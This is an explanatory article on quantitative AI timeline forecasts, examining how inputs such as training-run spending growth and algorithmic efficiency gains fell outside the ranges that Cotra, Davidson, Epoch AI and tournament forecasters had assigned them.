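# AI forecasting inputs that fell outside their stated ranges

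## What does it mean for an input to fall outside its range?

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) use a model to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. The model's inputs are quantities that people can measure or at least estimate, such as the growth of spending on training, the price of computing hardware, the pace of algorithmic improvement and the amount of computation that a human-level system would need. The output is usually an arrival date, the year by which the model gives a 50% chance that such a system exists.

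Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so forecasters often state them as ranges with a probability, such as "between 2 and 8, with 90% probability". An input misses its range when the outcome, or a later and better estimate, falls outside it. A miss isn't necessarily a mistake, since a 90% range leaves a 10% chance that the value lies outside it. Since 2020, several inputs have missed their ranges, more often toward faster progress than toward slower. Some of the best-known errors in AI forecasting involve numbers that were never given a range.

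### How a Monte Carlo model works

Many AI forecasters use the Monte Carlo method. A program draws a random value for each input according to the probabilities the forecaster assigned, computes the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution. The middle result is the median, and the 5th and 95th percentiles enclose a 90% range.

Three inputs are enough to show the mechanism. A training run is the single large computation in which an AI model learns from data. Training runs become more powerful because developers spend more on them, because each dollar buys more arithmetic operations (the unit is the FLOP, one operation by a computer), and because better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer operations. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy multiplies the three together:

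effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute measures computation in units of a base year's algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software.

In an invented example, a forecaster expects spending to double every year, with a 90% range of 1.33 to 3 times. Hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5 times a year (1.25 to 1.8), and algorithmic efficiency doubles (1.33 to 3). Multiplying the medians gives growth of 6 times a year. Multiplying the three low ends gives 2.2, and multiplying the three high ends gives 16. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the Monte Carlo range is narrower, about 3.3 to 11, because three independent draws are seldom all low or all high. If human-level AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest run (four orders of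 magnitude), and each drawn growth rate holds every year, the median wait is 5.1 years, with a 90% range of 3.9 to 7.7.

Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 4 each year, while spending and hardware match their medians. Combined growth is then a factor of 12 each year, and the wait shrinks to 3.7 years. That wait is outside the whole model's 90% range, although only one input fell outside its own range.

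### The models

Most of the inputs with a track record worth checking come from five models. The oldest is Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the computation needed by comparison with biological anchors, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. She left 10% of the probability for the case in which all the anchors fall far short, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. The report gave a 10% chance that someone could train such a system by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*,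 Marius Hobbhahn guessed that engineering, training and economic effect might take up to four more years.

Davidson's takeoff speeds model (2023) added a feedback loop to Cotra's framework: as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and that research produces better AI. Its main output is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with a median of about three years. The median date for full automation was 2043. Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a summary of 10,000 random draws of the inputs.

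Epoch AI's Direct Approach does not rely on biology. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, to estimate how much training a model would need before a trained expert could not tell its work from a human's over a long stretch. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combined this requirement with investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, and let the user change all four. With the default inputs, the median arrival date was 2036. Epoch presented this result as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, separate from its staff's overall views.

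In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published a timelines model, *Timelines Forecast*, alongside *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extended the trend in time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added months for each ability still missing. Lifland's median was 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second.

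Its successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came out that December. It forecasts both the automation of coding and what follows, up to superintelligence. It also allows for diminishing returns to research, which the April model left out. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff was late 2030. The project grounds only some of its inputs in data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

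### How many misses to expect

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. For 90% ranges it should be about 90%, so a forecaster who gives ten of them should expect one miss. If the ten are independent, the chance of no misses is 35%, of exactly one 39%, of two 19% and of three 6%. Two misses are therefore almost no evidence that the ranges are too narrow. The chance of four or more is only about 1%, so a forecaster with four misses has very probably drawn the ranges too narrow.

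People underestimate how fast the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of ranges. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the example of a company that forecasts monthly sales for the coming year, with a 95% range for each month. Each range has a 5% chance of missing. If the months are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve ranges misses is 46%.

A range's stated probability matters as much as its endpoints. Ten independent 80% ranges should produce two misses on average, and they produce four or more about 12% of the time, so four misses alone wouldn't show that the ranges were badly set. AI forecasters use both 80% and 90% ranges, which need care to compare. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the 80% ranges for the inputs to Epoch's Direct Approach with 90% ranges from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament,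 in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part. If a belief follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 90% range is 28% wider on that scale than its 80% range, so 2 to 8 becomes roughly 1.6 to 9.7. Each tournament range also runs from the median of the participants' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th, so it may not match any one person's opinion.

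### Why one shock can produce several misses

The 1% figure holds only if the inputs are independent, and the inputs to AI models are not. *Parameter Estimation for Multivariate Probability Distributions*, a textbook chapter on simulation, treats joint distributions as the rule in economic models because most of the variables are correlated. In AI, for example, a company that expects large profits buys more chips, which raises spending on training, and hires more researchers, which speeds up algorithmic progress. Its orders also give chip makers a reason to invest in better hardware.

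Davidson's model contains such a shock. At a moment he called "wake up", investors and companies realize how much AI could be worth. The resources going into hardware research then grow by about 17% a year instead of about 4%, those going into algorithms also grow faster, and developers devote a rapidly rising share of the world's chips to their largest training runs. A forecaster who placed wake-up five years too late would be wrong about all of these for the same reason.

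A shared cause makes many misses at once more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a boom, and each of ten inputs has a 50% chance of leaving its range in a boom and a 5.6% chance otherwise. Each range still has 90% coverage, and the expected number of misses is still one. But the chance of four or more misses is about 8%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. In the extreme case, where all ten inputs follow a single hidden quantity, they all miss together 10% of the time and never miss otherwise.

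So a count of misses overstates the evidence against a forecaster whenever the inputs share a cause. The forecaster is still partly responsible, because a model can include that dependence. Davidson imposed a strong correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, and later thought he had overdone the correlations. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the sizes of the missing abilities with a positive correlation, because if one ability proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. Including the correlation widens the output range. In the toy model above, three perfectly correlated inputs restore the full span from 2.2 to 16 times a year. A modeler who draws inputs independently when they actually move together reports too narrow a range for the arrival date, even if every input range is sound.

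### The error of a trend and the range of a forecast

Many ranges in this field began as error ranges around the slope of a past trend. For example, a statistician might fit a line to ten years of training runs and report that spending tripled each year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 3.3 times (the numbers are again invented). That range expresses uncertainty about how steep the past trend was, given scattered and imperfect data. If spending only doubles in each of the next three years, the new rate will be well outside the range, but it won't contradict the statistician's claim about the past.

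Chatfield distinguishes a confidence interval, which concerns a fixed but unknown quantity such as the slope, from a prediction interval, which concerns a value that does not exist yet. The prediction interval has to be wider. The teaching notes *Prediction intervals via MC* demonstrate the difference with a simulation that draws many plausible straight lines through a set of data points and plots the band that holds 95% of the lines. The band looks far too narrow for the points because it reflects only uncertainty about the line. A prediction interval must also account for the scatter of individual points around the line.

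An error range around a slope covers only uncertainty about the estimated parameters, which is one of four sources that the statistician Rob Hyndman lists in R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). The others are random error, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Hyndman and his colleagues tested a standard family of forecasting methods on held-back data and found that ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%. Chatfield cites a more extreme example from work by David Draper, in which ten econometric models built on data up to 1980 each gave a range for the 1990 oil price, and the actual price fell outside all ten. Only about a fifth of the real uncertainty was about the future within a given model, which is the only kind analysts normally count.

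Lifland and Jurkovic's model contains both sorts of range for the date when AI would master RE-Bench, the set of research-engineering tests used in their second method. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached mastery some time in 2026. The 80% band around the curve reflects only uncertainty about the highest attainable score, and they warned that it was "not meant to represent an epistemic state". Lifland's forecast was an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031. Only this forecast can be scored against the actual date, because neither of them claimed that the date would probably fall within the curve's band.

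### Four kinds of case

Reports that an input "blew through" its range lump together four different situations, and each later section sorts its inputs by them.

The actual value of a forecast quantity can fall outside the forecast range. This is a forecast miss in the full sense, and it tests foresight more directly than anything else on the list. For example, forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. That date has passed, so anyone can compare their ranges with the actual cost, though outsiders have to estimate it.

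An input can also fall outside its range when researchers re-estimate it. For example, researchers infer the pace of algorithmic progress in the 2010s from samples of models, and a later team with more data may arrive at a different rate for the same years. In that case, the forecaster was wrong about what had already happened, which can throw off an arrival date as much as a wrong prediction about the future. A re-estimate is weaker evidence of an error, though, because it has its own error range and a third estimate may move back toward the first.

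An input given as a single value has no range to fall outside. It will always be wrong to some degree, so the size of the error and its effect on the output matter instead. Cotra's report gave a wide distribution for the computation that transformative AI would need, but its model used single values for other central inputs, including algorithmic efficiency. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 look back at the report, quotes Hobbhahn's objection that this made the model overconfident. The post also makes the fair point that a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown how much depended on these inputs if they had been distributions.

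Davidson gave most of his inputs a best guess, a "conservative" value and an "aggressive" value, but attached no probabilities to the conservative and aggressive values. In the simulations, half the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. None fell outside that range, a limit Davidson acknowledged. A value beyond either end is a miss however the range is interpreted, because the simulations treated it as impossible.

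Finally, the definition may have changed between the forecast and the comparison. The superhuman coder, as defined in April 2025, had to be able to use 5% of the company's computing budget to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each working 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The automated coder, as defined in December 2025, only has to replace the coding staff. Comparing the new date for the automated coder with the old range for the superhuman coder therefore understates the delay, because the new milestone is easier to reach. The AI Futures Project avoided this by also running its new model on the old milestone, which put the median five years later than the time-horizon method had. Without such a conversion, a new number outside the old range does not establish that the original input missed its range.

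## Did spending on training runs grow faster than forecasters allowed?

The cost of the largest training runs grew much faster than participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected. The accuracy of the spending inputs in Cotra's, Davidson's and Epoch's models depends on whether spending means the cost of a run or the value of the hardware used for it. The two grew at different rates because runs became longer.

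### The tournament's question

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts about threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On questions about quantities, each participant gave 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile estimates. Participants could revise their forecasts until October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

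One of the 172 questions was how much the computation in the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters and at most 21 experts answered it. According to Hadshar, about a third of those experts came from fields other than AI or existential risk in general.

The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million, and their 95th percentile was about $70 million. The experts' median was $60 million. The experts had started much higher and came down during the discussions, while the superforecasters moved up a little. For 2030, the superforecasters gave a median of $100 million and a 95th percentile of $250 million. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar derived a doubling time of 8.4 years from the superforecasters' medians, which implies about $300 million for 2050.

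### What the largest runs cost

Developers seldom publish the cost of a run, so outsiders have to work it out from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the price of the hardware. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, treated the chips as an asset that loses 28% of its value each year as better chips come out, and charged each run for the value lost while it lasted. For a run of a few months, the hardware cost comes to roughly

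cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware × length of the run in years × 0.32

and electricity comes on top. By this formula, 90 days of training on hardware worth $500 million cost about $40 million. Another 90 days would double the cost, even if the company didn't buy a single extra chip.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million to train by this method, the highest figure for any publicly announced model up to the end of 2023. Costs based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. Including the experiments and failed attempts around the final run raises GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million, and the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A forecast of $35 million is slightly too low or too low by a factor of more than 20, depending on which cost is used. The tournament question was about the computation in a single experiment, so the $40 million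 figure or the rental price fits it best.

GPT-4's $40 million cost would have put the 2024 outcome within the superforecasters' range, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run cost about $400 million, nearly six times their 95th percentile. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, but the question also covered unreleased models, and Epoch AI counts the final runs of models released by the end of March 2025 toward OpenAI's 2024 spending. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be almost six times too high for the outcome to fall within the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarizes how 38 of the questions turned out, gives no official figure for this one, so classifying it as a full forecast miss relies on outside estimates.

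The next record was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million to train. Two methods gave the same median, one of which was a version of the depreciation method with 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity added. That cost is almost twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030, and it exceeds the $300 million that their medians imply for 2050. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive known run over time from Epoch's data. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, so no run with a published estimate had cost much more than Grok 4.

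### How fast costs grew

Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of training costs for 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs based on rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1). Google doesn't sell its own AI chips, so the researchers had to estimate what those chips cost. Excluding the models that used them raised the growth rate to about 2.9. The doubling time in the title of Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, is equivalent to growth of 2.8 times a year.

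Newer runs fit the trend only roughly. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record rose twelvefold in 28 months, or 2.9 times a year, but a tenfold rise between March 2023 and July 2026 is only 2.0 times a year. At the trend rate of 2.4 times a year, starting from GPT-4, the record would have been about $310 million when Grok 4 came out and about $740 million a year later. Grok 4 therefore cost more than the trend implied, but the known record has since fallen below the trend. Developers may have trained costlier models without disclosing enough to estimate their cost. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, more than twice the estimate for GPT-4.5.

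The tournament forecasts imply much slower growth, 6.4% to 11% a year for the superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for the experts. No participant stated these ranges. Hadshar calculated the growth rate between each group's 5th percentiles for 2024 and 2050, then between its 95th percentiles, and used the two rates as the ends of a range. These ranges are too narrow because costs could start near the median and end very high. For example, growth from the superforecasters' median for 2024 to their 95th percentile for 2050 would be about 14% a year.

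The ranges also describe average growth over 26 years, so nobody can score them before 2050. Still, the superforecasters can now be right only if costs almost stop growing. Growth of 11% a year from $70 million leads to about $1 billion in 2050. Costs will stay below that only if they grow by no more than about 3% a year from Grok 4's level.

### The inputs to the models

Epoch's Direct Approach used a faster rate, with an 80% range of 34% to 91.4% a year. Both tournament ranges lie entirely below it, even though they are 90% ranges. Hadshar traces Epoch's numbers to a 2023 analysis by Ben Cottier. That analysis also found that the computing cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and 2022, so Epoch's default was already much slower than one measure of the historical rate. The 2024 estimate of 2.4 times a year and the whole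 90% range around it are above the top of Epoch's range, 1.914 times a year. This counts as a miss by re-estimate, because most of the growth had already happened when Epoch chose its input.

Cotra expected the first $1 billion training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from 2020, or grow fourfold a year. She thought it likely that a single run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021. She based her forecast for growth after 2025 on what a company could afford. By 2040, she reasoned, an AI company could raise hundreds of billions of dollars for a project to train a transformative model, and the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the computation for the final run. That left about $100 billion for the final run. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double about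 every two years, or grow 1.4 times a year. She also capped the cost of a run at 1% of the largest economy's output, so once spending reached the cap, it could grow only as fast as that economy.

Cotra's 2020 forecast for 2025 was too high by a factor of about two. The estimated training costs of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 fall between her conservative figure of $300 million and her best guess of $1 billion. She had lowered her expectations slightly in 2022, after technology stocks fell. The superforecasters were off by a factor of eleven, even though they were forecasting only two years ahead, from 2022 to 2024.

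### Longer training runs

Scott Alexander, the author of Astral Codex Ten, judged Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending. He compared growth of 1.4 times a year in Cotra's model and 1.6 in Davidson's with 1.7 in Epoch's data, taking the numbers from a 2025 report card on Davidson's model by John Crox. Yet the cost of a run grew by about 2.5 times a year. Both statements can be true, because Alexander's figure measures the money that companies put into chips and data centers. Companies also kept those chips busy on a single run for longer, and the length of runs grew by about 1.5 times a year. In the cost formula the two factors multiply:

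1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 2.5

Cotra and Davidson left run length out of their models. At 1.5 times a year, run length grows by a factor of 11 over six years, which their models would miss however good their forecasts of hardware spending were. Run length can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. A three-month run would become a one-year run in less than three and a half years, and by then newer chips and algorithms would make it wasteful to keep going. Carrying the 2.5 figure forward for decades is therefore also a mistake, but a different one from leaving run length out.

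The equation's split between hardware and duration is also uncertain. Cottier and colleagues assumed that training time grew 1.2 times a year, which leaves 2.0 for hardware. When they estimated the purchase price of the hardware directly, it grew 2.5 times a year (2.1 to 3.0), and they attributed the difference to the different models in each sample. Cotra's 1.4 no longer looks close with either figure.

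Scoring Cotra's 1.4 as nearly right has two further problems. The input in her model was the computing cost of the most expensive training run, so 1.4 is most naturally compared with 2.4 or 2.5. It is also her rate for the years after 2025, whereas the measured rates come mostly from earlier years, for which she expected fourfold growth. The table uses 1.7 for hardware and 2.4 for the cost of a run.

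| Input | Growth per year | Against hardware spending (1.7) | Against the cost of a run (2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 90% range, 2024–2050 | 1.06–1.11 | too low | too low |
| Tournament experts, 90% range, 2024–2050 | 1.06–1.20 | too low | too low |
| Direct Approach, 80% range | 1.34–1.91 | inside | too low |
| Cotra, single value, after 2025 | 1.4 | 18% too low | 42% too low |
| Davidson, single value | 1.6 | 6% too low | 33% too low |

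Both tournament ranges were too low, whether spending is measured by investment in hardware or by the cost of a training run. Cotra's and Davidson's single values were also too low, though Davidson's was close for hardware. The Direct Approach range includes the observed growth in hardware investment but not the growth in the cost of a run. Epoch described the input as the yearly increase in willingness to spend on training runs, which favors comparing it with the cost of a run.

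Modest-looking gaps between yearly growth rates become large when they compound. Over six years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.9. Cotra's rate of 1.4 times a year multiplies it by 7.5, Davidson's 1.6 by about 17, the top of Epoch's range by about 49, and growth of 2.5 times a year by about 240. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the slowest of these rates leads to a $75 million run and the fastest to one that costs almost $10 billion.

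Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach and left its other inputs unchanged. The median arrival date moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' numbers and to 2052 with the experts'. Growth in spending contributed more to the shift than any other input, while starting at $35 million rather than $60 million made almost no difference.

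### Why the forecasters expected so little growth

Many participants took the current cost of a large run and applied a modest multiplier. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, noting that AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, Google's large language model from 2022, had cost roughly the same. Another team saw "serious belt-tightening" at Meta and Google and thought easy money might be over. It also expected a shortage of training text to keep models small, and predicted that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a mid-sized DeepMind model. Some forecasters wondered whether the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off".

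Others argued for higher numbers, citing competition between wealthy companies, the profits AI might bring, and the chance of a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Some followed Cotra and assumed that spending would climb quickly toward what technology companies could afford. These arguments supported forecasts above the median but did little to change the median.

The belief that costs had stalled was based on public information. According to the estimate Epoch used at the time, OpenAI had spent about $50 million on GPT-4 by August 2022. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was therefore too low when the tournament closed, although few people outside OpenAI could have known it. The superforecasters could still have allowed for a larger unreleased run, since the question included unreleased models. Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run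 was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. Hadshar found no mention of this possibility in the forecasters' arguments.

An outdated starting point explains much of the 2024 miss. A participant who started from a cost of $10 million in October 2022 and applied the true growth rate of 2.4 times a year would have forecast about $67 million for the end of 2024, still only a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. The same growth from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $270 million. The 2030 and 2050 forecasts have a different flaw, which is that participants expected growth itself to be slow. The superforecasters' medians rise by about 19% a year from 2024 to 2030 and by about 6% a year after that. A simple extrapolation would have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that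 extended the current trend. Questions about slow-moving quantities favored that rule, however.

The argument from tight budgets was reasonable in 2022, and Cotra cited the same downturn, but the argument did not hold for long. The largest developers now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing probably won't be the immediate limit on growth. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold.

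Those totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers as well as training, so they don't show how much the largest single run cost. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and the final run of GPT-4.5 would account for about 6% of that. One tournament team had suggested that total spending on AI training might "increase a good deal" while each experiment stayed small, because developers would build modular systems out of many separately trained parts.

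## Why were gains in algorithmic efficiency underestimated?

Developers can also get more out of each operation by improving a model's design, training method or training data. Cotra assumed that such improvements would cut the computation needed for transformative AI by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about 3 a year for language models. Over six years, the two rates compound to factors of about 5 and 730, a much larger gap than the one for spending.

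Cotra started from a benchmark with fairly slow progress and then lowered the rate further. But the later estimates also measure something different. Those published since 2025 range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold gains a year, depending on the task, model size and which kinds of training they include.

### How researchers measure efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking the least computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a test score, as methods improve. If that amount halves every *h* months, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) a year, or about 3.6/*h* orders of magnitude. A halving time of 12 months, for example, means efficiency doubles each year, a gain of 0.30 orders of magnitude.

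Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their reference point was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the wave of interest in the field with its results on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each newer network, they worked out how much training it needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which meant having the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs:

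training computation = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

Training AlexNet in 2012 took 90 passes through 1.28 million images. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy in four passes with half as many operations per image, which cut the total computation by a factor of 44. Over those seven years, the computation needed halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

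Even this simple measure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

Progress on other tasks was faster. In translation, the Transformer (the 2017 design behind most current language models) matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every six months. A second translation comparison gave a halving time of four months. Hernandez and Brown thought the ImageNet figure probably understated progress in the largest AI systems. Their method measures progress only after some model has reached the chosen level of performance, so it leaves out the improvements that made that level attainable. They guessed that reaching AlphaGo's strength at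 Go just by enlarging an older game-playing network could have taken 1,000 times as much computation, or more.

### How Cotra arrived at 1.3

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. Her explanation, which Astral Codex Ten reprints, relies mostly on the 16-month figure. She also had a range of 13 to 36 months for older problems, including chess and optimization software. That range came from a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which Cotra knew through someone else's summary and chose not to examine in detail.

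She then lengthened these halving times for two reasons. Researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, she argued, but they couldn't do the same for the compute needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one, so any reductions would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control before its compute requirement halved. Her final halving times ranged from about two to three and a half years, depending on the biological anchor. Astral Codex Ten puts the resulting efficiency gain at a factor of 1.3 per year and gives the same rate for Davidson's model.

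Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving times explains only about a third of the error. In orders of magnitude a year, her rate is 0.11, the ImageNet rate is 0.23 and Epoch's later rate is 0.48. That decision therefore contributed 0.12 to the gap, and the choice of source contributed 0.25. If Cotra had used the 16-month figure unchanged, her forecast would still have been too low by a factor of about 30 after six years.

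Her argument for slower progress was reasonable, but the paper she relied on contained both an argument for faster progress and faster results in translation. She acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust in the other direction.

In 2020, before Hobbhahn objected to the fixed value, Cotra agreed with a similar comment on her draft and said the uncertainty should be wide. But a distribution based on the 13-to-36-month range would also have excluded growth of 3 times a year, because that range is equivalent to 1.3 to 1.9 times a year. To include 3, Cotra would have had to give weight to the translation results.

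### The tournament's ImageNet question

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet would have improved over AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030, the same quantity that Hernandez and Brown had measured. Hadshar derived yearly rates from the participants' percentiles in the same way as for spending, so these ranges are also too narrow. The superforecasters' range was 0.09 to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, and the experts' was 0.15 to 0.23.

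The superforecasters' range was below the known trend of 0.23, so they expected a slowdown. One team calculated that extending the trend would raise the factor from 44 to 382 by the end of 2024 and to 9,768 by 2030. Several participants doubted that such growth could last. They noted that researchers had become more interested in very large models than in efficient ones, and that image classifiers might soon be good enough. One team also found that nobody had submitted an entry to OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficiency results, and took this as a sign of little interest.

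Epoch's rate of 3 doesn't fully establish that the low forecasts were wrong, because it comes mainly from language models trained before 2024, whereas the question concerned image classifiers between 2024 and 2030. Participants may have been right that ImageNet efficiency would improve slowly once researchers moved on to other problems. Using their answers in a model of transformative AI, as Hadshar did, assumes that efficiency grows at the same rate on ImageNet as it does in general.

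### Faster estimates for images and text

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's error to the choice of an easy task, on which researchers had already found the simple improvements. That can't be the whole explanation, because a different method gave a faster rate for ImageNet itself. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, which came out shortly after the tournament closed, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to published results and estimated a halving time of 9 months. The 95% interval ran from 3.6 to 25 months, so the estimate was also compatible with 16 months.

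For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The measure of performance was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. In simplified form, they fitted

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

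The effective quantities start from the actual number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training text, and grow exponentially with the model's publication date. If a 2022 model predicts text as well as a 2019 model with twice the parameters, the equation attributes the difference in parameters to three years of progress.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The actual estimate of the doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

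This interval depends on the chosen equation. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions, and combining the ten best gave 7.8 months with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6, which is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.6 to 256 a year. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, published in 2026, found that they don't, with differences of up to 61-fold in the computation that models needed for the same capability. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that unequal methods could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

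Epoch AI quoted the rate as 3× a year in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The table shows the forecasts and the early estimates on the same scale.

| Input or estimate | Halving time, months | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Contains 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, ImageNet | 16 | 1.7 | 0.23 | single value |
| Older problems, range Cotra used | 13–36 | 1.3–1.9 | 0.10–0.28 | no |
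| Cotra's input | about 32 | 1.3 | 0.11 | single value |
| Superforecasters, 90% range | 18–40 | 1.2–1.6 | 0.09–0.20 | no |
| Tournament experts, 90% range | 16–24 | 1.4–1.7 | 0.15–0.23 | no |
| Direct Approach, 80% range | 5.6–17 | 1.6–4.5 | 0.21–0.65 | yes |
| Direct Approach, alternative figures | 4.8–10 | 2.2–5.6 | 0.35–0.75 | yes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 95% interval | 3.6–25 | 1.4–10 | 0.14–1.02 | yes |
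| Ho and colleagues, 95% interval | 4.5–14.3 | 1.8–6.3 | 0.25–0.80 | yes |
| Epoch's later rate | 7.6 | 3.0 | 0.48 | – |

The Direct Approach appears twice because Hadshar gives its range as 0.21–0.65 in two tables and as 0.35–0.75 in a third. The first range is probably right, because Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 0.40, which was new when Epoch chose its input, is close to its middle but near the bottom of the second range. Both ranges contain 3 (about 0.48 as a base-10 log), so Epoch's input did not miss on this measure.

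### Large models gain more than small ones

Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year seems to imply a steady stream of inventions. Ho and colleagues calculated that progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to using as much as 22,000 times more computation, but cautioned that no comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000 times.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual improvements behind the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency. They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the older version needed. Most of the modern components reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only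 7.9. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76.

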